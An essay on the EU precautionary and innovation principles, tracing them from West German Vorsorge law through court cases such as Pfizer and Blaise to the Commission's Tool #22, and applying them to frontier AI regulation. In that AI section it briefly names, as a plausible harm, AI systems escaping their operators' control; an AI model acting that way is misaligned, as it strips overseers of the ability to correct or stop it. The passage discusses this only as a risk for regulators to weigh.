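# Precaution and Innovation Principles in Legal Mandates for Advanced AI

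## Background: mandates, uncertainty and the origins of the two principles

The precautionary principle, which is named in the treaties of the European Union (EU), allows public authorities to take protective measures against a plausible harm before anyone has proved that the harm exists or how large it is. The innovation principle is a newer proposal, first made by industry in 2013, that lawmakers should assess how every policy affects innovation and address the effects they find. Both principles are relevant when a government has to decide about a product or technology before the science is settled.

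Leaded petrol is a good example of such a decision. Refiners added lead to petrol between the 1920s and the 1990s, and in the early 1970s the West German government had to decide whether to limit it. Doctors already knew that large doses of lead poison people. The effects of the small amounts from car exhausts on city children were far less clear, and much of the research linking low exposure to cognitive disorders came later. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, lists leaded petrol among the cases in which governments learned the lesson decades late, despite early warnings.

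Under the precautionary principle, the regulator may limit lead as soon as it has plausible evidence of harm, without waiting for a conclusive study. It should keep the limit proportionate to the possible damage and review it when new data arrive. Under the innovation principle, which nobody had yet formulated, the regulator would first assess whether a limit would stop refiners and engine makers from developing better fuels or push them to do so. It would then write the limit to leave them room to innovate, for instance by setting a maximum lead level and a deadline and letting firms decide how to comply.

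A regulator can do all of this at once. It becomes difficult when the assessment finds a large, well-documented cost to industry but there is still little evidence of harm, because neither principle includes a rule for weighing one against the other. West Germany did limit lead, and the federal government later reported that lead levels in city air had fallen as expected (Bundesregierung, 1978).

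### The basic vocabulary

What a regulator may do in such a case depends on its mandate, meaning the aims, duties and powers that a statute gives it. Statutes usually state their aims in an objective clause, an article near the beginning. In EU laws, a preamble of numbered recitals comes before the articles. Recitals explain why lawmakers passed the law, and courts use them to interpret it, but they are not binding, so it matters a good deal where in a law a principle appears. RECIPES's *Precaution and innovation*, a March 2020 brief from an EU-funded research project, examined 94 EU acts then in force that named the precautionary principle. Only 27 did so in their binding provisions, and most of the others named it in the recitals. Many other acts apply precaution without using the term.

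Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on exposure and likelihood. Lead is hazardous both in a sealed drum and in street air, but only the lead in the air puts a passing child at much risk. Lawmakers can restrict a substance because of what it is or because of how people come into contact with it, and much of the dispute over precaution is about which they should do. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) reports critics' complaint that the principle favours hazard over risk and so draws attention to worst cases.

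Bourguignon also uses separate terms for different degrees of knowledge. Where the impacts and their probabilities are known, governments practise ordinary prevention. Uncertainty means that impacts are likely but their probabilities are unknown, and ignorance means that the impacts themselves are unknown.

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of a danger, and risk management is the political decision on what to do about it. For example, scientists can estimate how much lead children have in their blood and what it does to them, but they can't determine by measurement how many affected children justify rebuilding a refinery.

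### How the EU makes and applies its laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost all EU legislation. Before it proposes a major law, its staff write an impact assessment that compares the options and their costs. Supporters of the innovation principle most want innovation considered at this stage. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. Both must agree on the same text, often after heavy amendment. The result is usually either a regulation, which applies directly throughout the Union, or a directive, which each state must turn into national law.

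Legislation of this kind mostly sets criteria and a procedure and leaves the decisions on individual products for later. For example, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide ingredient submits a file of studies. The authority of one member state makes a first assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority, an expert agency, reviews it and publishes an advisory conclusion. The Commission then drafts the decision and puts it to a committee of officials from the member states, who vote by qualified majority. This requires at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If neither this committee nor an appeal committee reaches such a majority for or against, the Commission may decide alone.

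Formally, agencies assess risk, and the Commission and the states manage it. In practice the two tasks overlap, because an agency has to choose which studies to trust and how wide a safety margin to apply, and those choices can be more or less cautious.

A company or government that objects to a measure can go to the EU courts in Luxembourg. Judges check the procedure and whether the measure is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. They do not redo the science, and they overturn a complex technical judgment only for a manifest error of assessment, that is, a plain error. The RECIPES researchers found them reluctant to go further. This limited review leaves most of the choice with whoever holds the mandate.

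### From Vorsorge to the EU treaties

Precaution entered law in West Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means providing for the future, as a household does when it saves, and "precaution" conveys only part of that meaning. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) draw on the researcher Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen to describe *Vorsorge* as an idea of good government that justifies wide state intervention in the economy and in technology. They trace this idea to a heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s, which is an odd date because the Nazis ruled Germany from 1933. The statutory record begins with air pollution in the 1970s.

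Before the federal air-pollution act took effect in April 1974, German authorities treated factory smoke as a matter of trade and police law. Their traditional task was to avert dangers, and a danger required a sufficient probability of damage, based on general experience or science. A remote possibility was not enough. Under section 5 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz* (1974), operators of plants that need a permit must run them so that they cannot cause harmful effects. They must also take precautions against such effects, in particular through measures that match the state of the art. An official can therefore require a filter because good filters exist, without evidence that a particular chimney makes the neighbours ill. *Precautionary principle*, published by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), counts this section among the explicit legal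 forms of the principle. It adds that precaution can lower the standard of proof, so that plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough for the state to act and the polluter then has to refute them.

Economic objections came almost at once. After the oil crisis cut industrial production, critics accused environmental policy of holding back the recovery. A court temporarily halted construction of a coal-fired power station at Voerde, and the legal certainty of investments became a political issue. The West German government replied in 1978 that ecology and economy complement each other in the long run, and promised a firmer basis for the pollution limits used in permit procedures. The complaint that precaution slows growth is therefore at least a generation older than the innovation principle.

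The federal government's guidelines (Bundesregierung, 1986) begin with the limits of scientific knowledge. A European inventory of existing chemicals was expected to list about 98,000 substances, and scientists knew enough about the effects of low doses over long periods for only a few of them. The government concluded that gaps in knowledge must not lead it to give up precaution. It relied on a December 1985 judgment on a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in which the Federal Administrative Court held that authorities must also consider harms they cannot rule out because scientists can neither confirm nor deny the causal link. The court called this a "potential for concern", which falls short of danger.

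The German government also subjected precaution to a proportionality test. Measures had to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and officials had to weigh their cost against the gain in environmental quality. The government wanted precaution to produce new technology as well, so it added something like an innovation policy. It would announce demanding targets early and let firms compete to find ways of meeting them. For low-emission cars, it set stricter future standards and gave tax breaks for early compliance.

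Governments then wrote the idea into international agreements, notably on the North Sea. In 1987 ministers from the surrounding states accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". By 1990 they had gone much further, promising to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

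The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is milder. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This requires little beyond giving up one excuse for delay. A government may still do nothing because it thinks the threat minor or the measure too expensive, and states need only apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Garnett and Parsons reprint the threshold as "serious and irreversible", which would exclude serious damage that can be repaired.

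Other versions are much stricter, and Bourguignon arranges them on a scale. At the mild end, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the middle it justifies action, and at the strict end it obliges the authorities to regulate until someone has proved there is no hazard. Garnett and Parsons put Rio towards the mild end and the Wingspread Statement of 1998 at the strict end. In that statement, a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. People who disagree about "the" precautionary principle often have different versions in mind.

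The EU's member states made their own commitment to precaution four months before the Rio conference. They signed the Maastricht Treaty on 7 February 1992, and it entered into force on 1 November 1993 (CVCE, *The Treaty on European Union (1992)*). The article on the environment, then numbered 130r, later became Article 174 and is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). In the consolidated text, Article 191(2) commits environmental policy to "a high level of protection" and provides that it "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on the principles of preventive action, rectifying damage at source and making the polluter pay (European Union, 2012).

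The treaty does not define precaution, but Article 191(3) balances it by requiring the Union to take account of the available scientific data, economic and social development, and "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". The article covers only environmental policy. In practice, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the principle also applies to consumer policy, food law and the health of people, animals and plants. This wider scope comes largely from guidance that the Commission issued in 2000 and a series of court judgments.

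The innovation principle has no comparable legal history. The European Risk Forum, a Brussels group of multinational companies and trade associations, launched the term in 2013, and the Commission took it up in 2017 as a tool for assessing how its new initiatives affect innovation. No treaty article mentions it. The treaties do require the Union to promote scientific and technological advance, so innovation is a legitimate aim of EU law, but the innovation principle would go further and have lawmakers check every policy against that aim. In early 2020, the RECIPES researchers found the principle in no EU legislation or member state's legal order. An environmental regulator can therefore cite the treaty to support precaution, but must rely on policy papers or the objective clause of its own statute to give weight to innovation.

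### Why frontier AI raises the same choice

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks. Their developers often cannot say exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. The nearest term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", from the 2024 AI Act.

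Regulators of these models face a harder version of the leaded-petrol decision. They can name plausible harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or systems that escape their operators' control, but they cannot reliably estimate how likely those harms are. If they wait for proof, it may come in the form of irreversible damage, but if they restrict a model early, they may deprive people of useful medicine or software to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

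Lead remained the same substance during the seventy years researchers studied it, but developers may replace an AI model within months, before an expert agency has finished its opinion. Much of the evidence about a model also comes from the company that built it. In Bourguignon's terms, some of the dangers are matters of uncertainty, and a regulator can respond by limiting who has access to a capability. Others are closer to ignorance, where a regulator can at most limit the size of the surprise. Some of the bodies that make these decisions must also promote AI, which gives them a dual mandate.

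## How the precautionary principle works as a legal test

Because the treaties leave precaution undefined, first judges and then officials had to work out what it allows. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because scientists suspected that mad cow disease could pass to people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in May 1998, holding that when health risks are uncertain, the EU institutions can act without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent".

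A year later the member states' governments asked for guidelines, and the European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Communication does not change the law, but the EU courts check whether the Commission has kept to guidelines it has published. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, found only one definition of the principle in EU risk legislation, in the General Food Law of 2002.

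### From suspicion to decision

Officials start by identifying a potentially harmful effect of a product, substance or process. A preliminary scientific evaluation must then give them reasonable grounds for concern that the effect could be worse than the EU's chosen level of protection allows.

They then ask scientists for as complete a risk assessment as the data permit, in four steps. In the case of leaded petrol, scientists would establish that lead can damage the nervous system, work out how the damage rises with the dose and estimate how much lead city children take in. From these findings they would estimate how many children will be harmed and how badly. The European Commission wants the scientists to record any gaps at each step.

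Scientists build some caution into their estimates. When they derive an acceptable daily intake from animal tests, for example, they add a safety factor because people may be more sensitive than the test animals. The Commission treats this as ordinary good practice. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too limited to set such margins, typically because scientists suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it.

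At that point politicians and officials take over from the scientists. The Commission calls the question of how much risk a society should accept an "eminently political" decision. Officials have to consider what might happen if they do nothing, and they should not treat a lack of proof of cause and effect as a reason for inaction. They should also take account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible and reputable. They may still decide to do nothing, or they may fund research or warn the public, neither of which requires a binding legal act.

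### Limits on the measure

Officials are therefore fairly free to decide whether to act. If they do act, the guidelines set conditions on how they do it. Most of these conditions apply to any measure against a risk, including a well-understood one.

Companies invoke proportionality more than any other condition. The measure has to fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should look for a milder measure that protects people equally well, such as tighter controls, a provisional limit or a safer substitute. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. The Commission also favours early action when harm appears ten or twenty years after exposure, because only measures taken at the time of exposure can reduce it. Officials should count those delayed effects when they judge whether a measure goes too far.

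Measures must also be non-discriminatory and consistent. Officials must treat comparable situations alike, whatever country a product comes from, because the Commission feared that governments would use precaution to disguise protectionism. Consistency means that a measure against a poorly understood product should be similar in kind and scope to those already in force for comparable products whose scientific data are complete.

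Officials must then compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. The comparison includes an economic analysis where possible, but also covers matters such as whether the public will accept the risk. The Commission follows the courts in giving public health more weight than economic considerations. Lost innovation can count as a cost of acting, though the guidelines do not mention it specifically.

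Finally, officials have to review the measure as the science develops. They may keep it, with no expiry date, for as long as the data remain inconclusive and they consider the risk too high. World trade rules on food safety and animal and plant health are a little stricter, because a government that acts on insufficient evidence must seek more and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission accepts that a lack of money or political interest does not excuse long delays, but it does not suggest what should happen if nobody does the research.

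### Who has to prove what

The guidelines also allow officials to make a company responsible for producing the missing evidence. What scholars often call the weak and strong versions of the principle differ in practice mainly on who has to provide evidence. Under a weak version, the authority still has to show a plausible risk, whereas a strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

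In EU law, who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, lawmakers treat a substance as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission wrote that lawmakers may not authorise such a substance, except for tests, until the risk to human health can be evaluated with sufficient certainty. For most other products, according to the EUR-Lex summary of the guidelines, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger.

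Environmental groups wanted the strong version to apply everywhere. While the Commission was drafting, edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle* reported that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of these groups, had called for action on reasonable suspicion and a reversed burden of proof. The Commission agreed to shift the burden case by case but refused to make this a general rule.

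The best-known attack on the strong version comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator refuses a new medicine because its maker can't prove that it is safe. Some patients may die whom the medicine would have saved. Nobody has disproved that risk, so the same rule also forbids the refusal. Sunstein made a similar point about nuclear power, since a country that gives it up may burn more coal. He thought people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some risks and overlook others, for instance by trusting nature more than technology.

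Noah Sachs, another American legal scholar, replied in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that Sunstein had caricatured the strong version. Sachs sees it as a default rule under which whoever wants to impose a serious risk on others has to investigate and justify it, and the regulator may then accept the risk. The rule does not require zero risk or stop anyone from considering trade-offs, and American law already applies it to new medicines without paralysing the regulator.

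In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that anyone who applies the principle must decide how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, before precaution is due. They must then apply the same thresholds to the precaution itself. A ban fails only if the evidence that it does harm is also strong enough, and often it isn't. Sunstein himself, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

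I find Sachs convincing where a company can test its product before wide use, as a pesticide maker can. If the decisive evidence appears only after wide use, his default works as a ban, and someone has to ask what people lose by it. The Commission's comparison of action with inaction is meant to ensure that someone does. Prior-approval laws, however, require the applicant to prove that the product is safe without requiring anyone to prove that going without it is safe.

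### Pfizer: how much evidence is enough

The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) decided *Pfizer* on 11 September 2002. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors use against some human infections. Danish veterinary scientists warned that bacteria in livestock could become resistant to the whole class and pass the resistance to people. They conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. Denmark banned the additive anyway, under a clause that let a state suspend an EU approval on its own territory.

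The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). In July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much antibiotic resistance passes from livestock to people. Days later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats as evidence of such transfer. SCAN replied that the study added nothing new. In December the Council withdrew the EU approvals of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the decision in court.

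*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), a note on the judgment, explains that the judges first set the minimum evidence required. The Council did not need conclusive proof, because by definition nobody has it when precaution is at issue. But it needed more than "mere conjecture", and the scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the risk. A purely hypothetical risk was not enough because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do any harm, so officials could ban any additive and no company could prove them wrong. The judges added that the law already provided for precaution by requiring approval before sale.

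Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had gone against its own scientists. The judges answered that SCAN only gives advice. Its members have scientific legitimacy but are not accountable to voters, and decisions about acceptable risk belong to politically responsible institutions. An institution that rejects a scientific opinion must still give specific reasons, at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council passed this test because it had relied mainly on material in SCAN's own opinion. It could draw a different conclusion from that material because SCAN had written about an immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council was worried about a lasting one across the EU.

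The rat study posed more of a problem because no independent committee had assessed it properly. SCAN had given no reasons for dismissing it, and the other committee that looked at it consisted of national officials. The judges held that the institutions may do without independent advice only in exceptional circumstances. They found such circumstances here, reasoning that the Council already knew enough from SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments. They excused the institutions again in *Alpharma*, a twin case decided the same day. The Commission had not consulted SCAN about the antibiotic in question at all, but the judges accepted opinions on the other antibiotics and general reports on resistance instead.

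Pfizer also argued that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new drugs were on the way and that only patients with weak immune systems were in danger. The judges replied that resistance was a worldwide problem and virtually irreversible, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting weak patients is a legitimate aim. They found no manifest error and ruled against Pfizer. The Council had described the ban as an interim measure pending further investigation, but the EU never lifted it and, from 2006, banned the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters.

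### Artegodan, Gowan and Blaise

In *Artegodan v Commission*, decided two months after *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law. The case concerned the Commission's order that member states withdraw their approvals of appetite suppressants such as amfepramone. In the passage Bourguignon quotes, the principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks" to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones.

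That is a duty to act, which is stronger than the formula in the beef case. The Commission still lost, because the judges held that it had no power to order the withdrawals and that, in any case, the authorities had changed their view of what makes a slimming drug effective without any new data. An authority needs new evidence to take an approved medicine off the market, though the evidence need only raise reasonable doubts.

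The Commission did better in the European Court of Justice's *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), which concerned the fungicide fenarimol. The United Kingdom, which assessed it for the EU, had favoured approval since 1996. The Commission suspected that fenarimol disrupts hormones and asked for a further study on fish. After that study, the British assessors still considered the risk to fish acceptable. A scientific committee judged that reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to people, but it found no convincing evidence of most other reproductive effects.

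In October 2004 the Commission proposed approving fenarimol for ten years. Several member states objected, and the final directive allowed it for only 18 months, on crops such as tomatoes and melons. It excluded vines, apples, pears and peaches, which had been the producer's main market. An Italian court asked whether such restrictions could stand after a largely favourable assessment, and the Court of Justice held that they could.

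In *Blaise*, the European Court of Justice (2019) had to decide whether lawmakers themselves had been cautious enough. In September 2016, 21 people entered shops in Ariège, France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. At their trial, they argued necessity and the precautionary principle in their defence. The French court asked the European Court whether the EU's pesticide regulation complied with that principle, partly because companies supply the safety studies on their own products.

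The Court of Justice held that lawmakers must comply with the precautionary principle when they write rules on pesticides. The rules must give authorities enough information to identify harmful effects and assess them using the most reliable data. The Court found that the pesticide regulation met this standard. It reasoned that making companies prove safety supports precaution because it removes any presumption that a pesticide is harmless. Authorities must also consider evidence that contradicts the company's studies, and must refuse approval if the proof is insufficient. Whether they had done so for glyphosate was a separate question, because mistakes in one approval do not make the general rules unlawful.

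### What judges leave alone

The manifest error standard explains most of these results. Under it, judges check whether an institution got its facts right, took scientific advice and gave reasons, but they do not decide how much risk is too much or what a gain in safety is worth.

Courts applying this standard have upheld both strict and lenient decisions. They upheld a ban in *Pfizer* and an approval system that activists considered lax in *Blaise*. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, challenged the Commission's renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. According to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's digest, the Commission told the General Court that it had considered the availability of alternatives and the socio-economic impact, and had imposed strict measures to reduce the risk. The judges found no manifest error. An outsider can therefore infer rather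 little from a precautionary clause about how strict a regulator will be, and may learn more from the regulator's other aims and duties.

Challengers sometimes win. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat, after a field study had found a worker exposed to more than the acceptable level. Judges later found a manifest error in the EU's classification of the white pigment titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen, but they upheld EU restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides. Judges also use the principle to interpret unclear laws, as in the 2018 *Confédération paysanne* case on gene-edited organisms.

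Leonelli calls the approach in *Paraquat* a "quantitative threshold". Judges can intervene when the evidence shows that a risk exceeds a limit regulators have already accepted, but they will not ask whether an uncertain risk is worth running. She considers this legally sound but thinks it misses the core of the principle, which for her is a political argument about which risks a society should accept. Lawmakers and regulators have to settle that argument. She also concludes from *Blaise* that the harder problem is often how authorities apply good rules.

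Critics of the case law worry, conversely, that precaution gives officials too much freedom to impose restrictions. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* objects that the judges in *Gowan* accepted the Commission's reliance on precaution without asking whether it had done its analysis properly. The British academic Bill Durodié had earlier criticized the policy behind such decisions, arguing in *The True Cost of Precautionary Chemicals Regulation* (2003) that the Commission's plans for chemicals would impose heavy costs for doubtful gains in health.

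Leonelli replies that the critics' alternative is no more neutral. A regulator who waits for positive proof of harm has also made a value judgement, that people should bear uncertain risks for the sake of cheaper regulation. She is right, and her point supports leaving the final decision to politicians, but it doesn't answer the complaint about *Gowan*, which concerns the reasons the Commission gave. In *Pfizer* the judges had required an institution that rejects advice to give reasons as rigorous as that advice. If courts enforced that requirement consistently, politicians could still choose the level of risk, and companies and campaigners could see which part of a decision rested on evidence.

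## How the innovation principle entered EU policy

EU courts rarely overturn precautionary measures, so a company that wants lighter rules has more to gain by influencing a law while the Commission is still drafting it. The European Risk Forum intended the innovation principle for use at that stage. The principle has since appeared in several EU texts, but none of them obliges lawmakers to apply it.

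### From an open letter to a Council footnote

On 24 October 2013, the chief executives of twelve multinationals sent an open letter to the presidents of the Commission, the European Council and the Parliament. They complained that recent regulatory policy was harming innovation in Europe and proposed a principle that whenever officials consider a policy or regulatory decision, they should assess and address its impact on innovation "as a driver for jobs and growth". The legal scholars Reins and Ala-Lahti (2025) trace what became of this idea in *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, an article in the *Journal of Environmental Law*.

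Under the definition, officials must assess how a rule affects innovation and then address that effect. The companies did not specify how large an effect must be before officials have to respond, or what counts as innovation. Nor did they attach conditions like those that limit precautionary measures.

In France, large companies tried to give a similar principle constitutional rank as a counterweight to the precautionary principle, which has been part of the constitution since 2005 through Article 5 of the Environmental Charter. The attempt failed. If it had succeeded, French judges would have had two constitutional principles to weigh against each other.

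*The "innovation principle" trap* (2018), by Corporate Europe Observatory, traces the next steps in Brussels. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and opposes the principle, but its account draws on documents it obtained through freedom of information requests and on a chronology that Dutch officials prepared for it.

In November 2014 the chief executives of 22 companies asked the new Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to make the innovation principle an overarching priority. In June 2015 the European Risk Forum and two larger business groups, BusinessEurope and the European Roundtable of Industrialists, suggested that the EU institutions apply an innovation checklist to every initiative. The research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, spoke in favour of the principle on the same day. Within months his department had used the term in a staff working document, and the only source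 it cited was the business groups' paper.

The Netherlands chaired the Council in the first half of 2016 and wanted innovation to be a central theme. A working group meeting on 1 April showed that other governments hardly knew the innovation principle. Six days later the business groups held a breakfast for national officials, where the Dutch could explain the text they wanted ministers to adopt. Ministers endorsed the principle in their conclusions of 26–27 May. Some governments had asked for wording to protect the precautionary principle and others had resisted, so they settled on a footnote saying "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Dutch officials thought that naming the two principles side by side in the main text would have devalued precaution.

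Council conclusions state a political position and create no legal duties, and Article 191(2) TFEU already bound environmental policy to the precautionary principle, so the footnote made no difference in law. But it shows that some governments saw a possible conflict between the two principles from the start.

A month later the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank, published a strategy note called *Towards an Innovation Principle Endorsed by Better Regulation*. The Centre accepted precaution where a preliminary scientific assessment justifies concern, and argued that good regulation should balance safety against innovation. The note was advice and did not bind anyone, including the Commission. In 2018 the Commission invoked the principle in communications on research policy and the single market, which are also non-binding policy statements.

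### Recital 6

The principle reached EU legislation in April 2021, when the Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research programme. Recital 6 encourages funded projects to draw on rules that favour innovation, and to prompt new ones, "in line with the innovation principle", to turn European research into innovation faster.

This is less than the companies asked for in 2013. The sentence is about research projects and does not require the Commission to assess its own proposals. As with any recital, judges could use it only to interpret the rest of the regulation, which is about research funding, so it seems very unlikely to decide a dispute over a pesticide or an AI model.

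The recital was nevertheless controversial. *The innovation principle is a regulatory trojan horse from the industry*, by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, traces the principle to a forum whose members had included British American Tobacco and Philip Morris. Reins and Ala-Lahti object that the Horizon Europe regulation contains no substantive reference to precaution, although it funds potentially risky technologies. This omission matters less because researchers who turn their results into a pesticide or a medicine still need approval under the laws for those products.

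Since then the EU institutions have used the term unevenly. In a non-binding recommendation on energy efficiency in September 2021, the Commission called the innovation principle an "underlying policy principle". The Commission left the principle out of its new European Innovation Agenda in 2022.

### How Tool #22 works

The principle has had the most practical influence through the Commission's internal working methods, known as Better Regulation. These include guidelines on how staff should prepare, assess and review laws, and a toolbox of more detailed advice. The July 2023 edition of Tool #22, on research and innovation, covers how to take innovation into account at three stages in the life of a policy.

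The earliest stage is agenda-setting, when the Commission decides which problems to take up. Officials look for early signs of important technologies, a method called horizon scanning, to avoid writing laws around products that will soon be out of date. The research department was also setting up a Regulatory Advice Mechanism to advise colleagues on which innovations are desirable and what kinds of rules would help them spread safely.

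At the impact assessment stage, officials consider each option's effect on innovation under five headings. Suppose the Commission were drafting a limit on lead in petrol today. Under flexibility, officials would ask whether the law sets a maximum lead content and lets refiners decide how to meet it, or prescribes an additive that may soon be obsolete. Under compliance costs, they would estimate whether refiners would have to buy new equipment with money they would otherwise spend on research. Under legal certainty, they would ask whether refiners know what the limit requires and when the Commission will review it. Under timing, they would check whether engine makers can adapt before the deadline. Under the single market, they would ask whether every member state will apply the limit in the same way and whether it fits the rules for related sectors.

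None of these questions is about children's health. Officials deal with that under other tools, such as Tool #18, which helps them identify economic, social and environmental impacts. Under Tool #13 they may justify intervention before there is definitive evidence of harm. But the precautionary principle does not appear in Tool #22, and Reins and Ala-Lahti found no adequate guidance on how to combine the two. An official who concludes that a lead limit will drain research budgets but may protect children therefore has little help in comparing these effects.

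In the last stage, implementation, officials can choose among several ways of making a law adaptable. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. An experimentation clause lets authorities relax a rule for a trial. Under the top-runner approach, lawmakers raise the minimum standard to match the best products as they improve. The toolbox also includes outcome-oriented laws and tests of alternatives.

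Some of these techniques suit a cautious regulator better than others. The top-runner approach can make protection stricter over time, much as West Germany hoped to do with its announced targets for cars. A sunset clause may remove a safeguard before anyone knows how much harm a new technology does. Reins and Ala-Lahti point out that choosing the best technology conflicts with keeping the law neutral between technologies, which Tool #22 also recommends.

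Officials are supposed to use the toolbox selectively, so they need not apply Tool #22 to every proposal. Although the courts hold the Commission to its published guidelines, a company would therefore struggle to win a case on the ground that officials had not used the tool.

The Commission is also changing the better regulation system around the tool. In September 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, debated the plans with a commissioner. It supported simpler rules but wanted stronger evidence and clearer safeguards (EESC, *Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026). National ministers debated better regulation principles on 3 December (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Penfrat (2026), the environmental law group ClientEarth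 accused the Commission of using a new Better Regulation handbook to build corporate influence into its rulebook. Officials may therefore soon stop using the 2023 version of Tool #22.

### Whether the EU needs the principle

Critics of the innovation principle point first to its origins in the European Risk Forum. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the Forum's members came from heavily regulated industries such as chemicals, oil and tobacco. In a March 2015 meeting with the Commission's research department, the Forum complained that REACH, the EU's chemicals law, stigmatised certain products, and argued that such legislation should trigger the innovation principle. The Forum's chair, Dirk Hudig, replied to critics that the tobacco companies had taken no part in launching or promoting the principle. Corporate Europe Observatory found British American Tobacco on the participant list for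 a 2017 meeting about it.

Andrea Renda and Felice Simonelli defended the innovation principle in a 2019 study that supported the Commission's interim evaluation of it. According to Reins and Ala-Lahti, Renda and Simonelli accepted that the idea came from industry but thought the Commission had since developed it carefully, step by step. They also found that established companies had not asked the EU to sacrifice precaution for innovation. They thought the principle complements precaution by "increasing the salience of innovation during all phases of the policy cycle".

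The wording has changed since 2013, when the companies wanted innovation assessed as a source of jobs and growth. Under the Commission's later working definition, lawmakers should encourage innovation that contributes to the EU's environmental, social and economic goals. A drafter who follows the later version could favour a strict lead limit because it pushes refiners towards cleaner fuel. So the principle's industry origin is a good reason to look closely at how officials use it, but does not determine what it now requires.

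Renda and Simonelli also found serious weaknesses in the principle. It had no clear legal basis or agreed definition, many officials and stakeholders knew little about it, and the people meant to apply it often lacked the skills. If many officials barely knew the principle in 2019, it can't have done much by then to promote innovation or undermine precaution.

The innovation principle's legal status is less open to dispute. Reins and Ala-Lahti conclude that it is policy guidance and not, at present, a legal principle. EU judges can recognise a general principle before it appears in a treaty, as they did with proportionality and fundamental rights. In the early 1980s, years before the Maastricht Treaty named the precautionary principle, the Court of Justice also let member states place proportionate restrictions on products whose health effects were uncertain. Reins and Ala-Lahti explain that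 such recognition depends on a principle's normative weight, its recurrence across the legal order and its fit with the aims of the treaties.

How often the term appears in documents is the part that lobbyists can most easily influence. Geert van Calster, a law professor at Leuven, suspected industry of pursuing this strategy. He told Dutch journalists that the more documents include the term, the more people can be convinced "that it really is a principle". Campaigners therefore had reason to fight over a recital even though it did almost nothing by itself.

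The legal scholar Charlotte Ducuing raised a different objection in 2022, when she assessed the innovation principle against the principle of democracy. According to Reins and Ala-Lahti's summary, she argues that its supporters treat science as a stable and uncontroversial basis for making law. It is unclear how anyone could scientifically measure a law's friendliness to innovation, and the innovations would appear long after lawmakers had voted. If she is right, an official who scores a draft law for its effect on future inventions is making a political guess that looks like a technical finding.

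Her objection has less force against parts of Tool #22, because officials can estimate compliance costs and check whether a deadline is realistic. It is much stronger when a company claims that a rule will prevent products nobody has invented yet. In *Pfizer* the judges held that officials may not restrict a product because of a purely hypothetical risk, and it would be consistent to ask for some evidence of lost innovation too. Neither the 2013 definition nor the Commission's later one requires such evidence.

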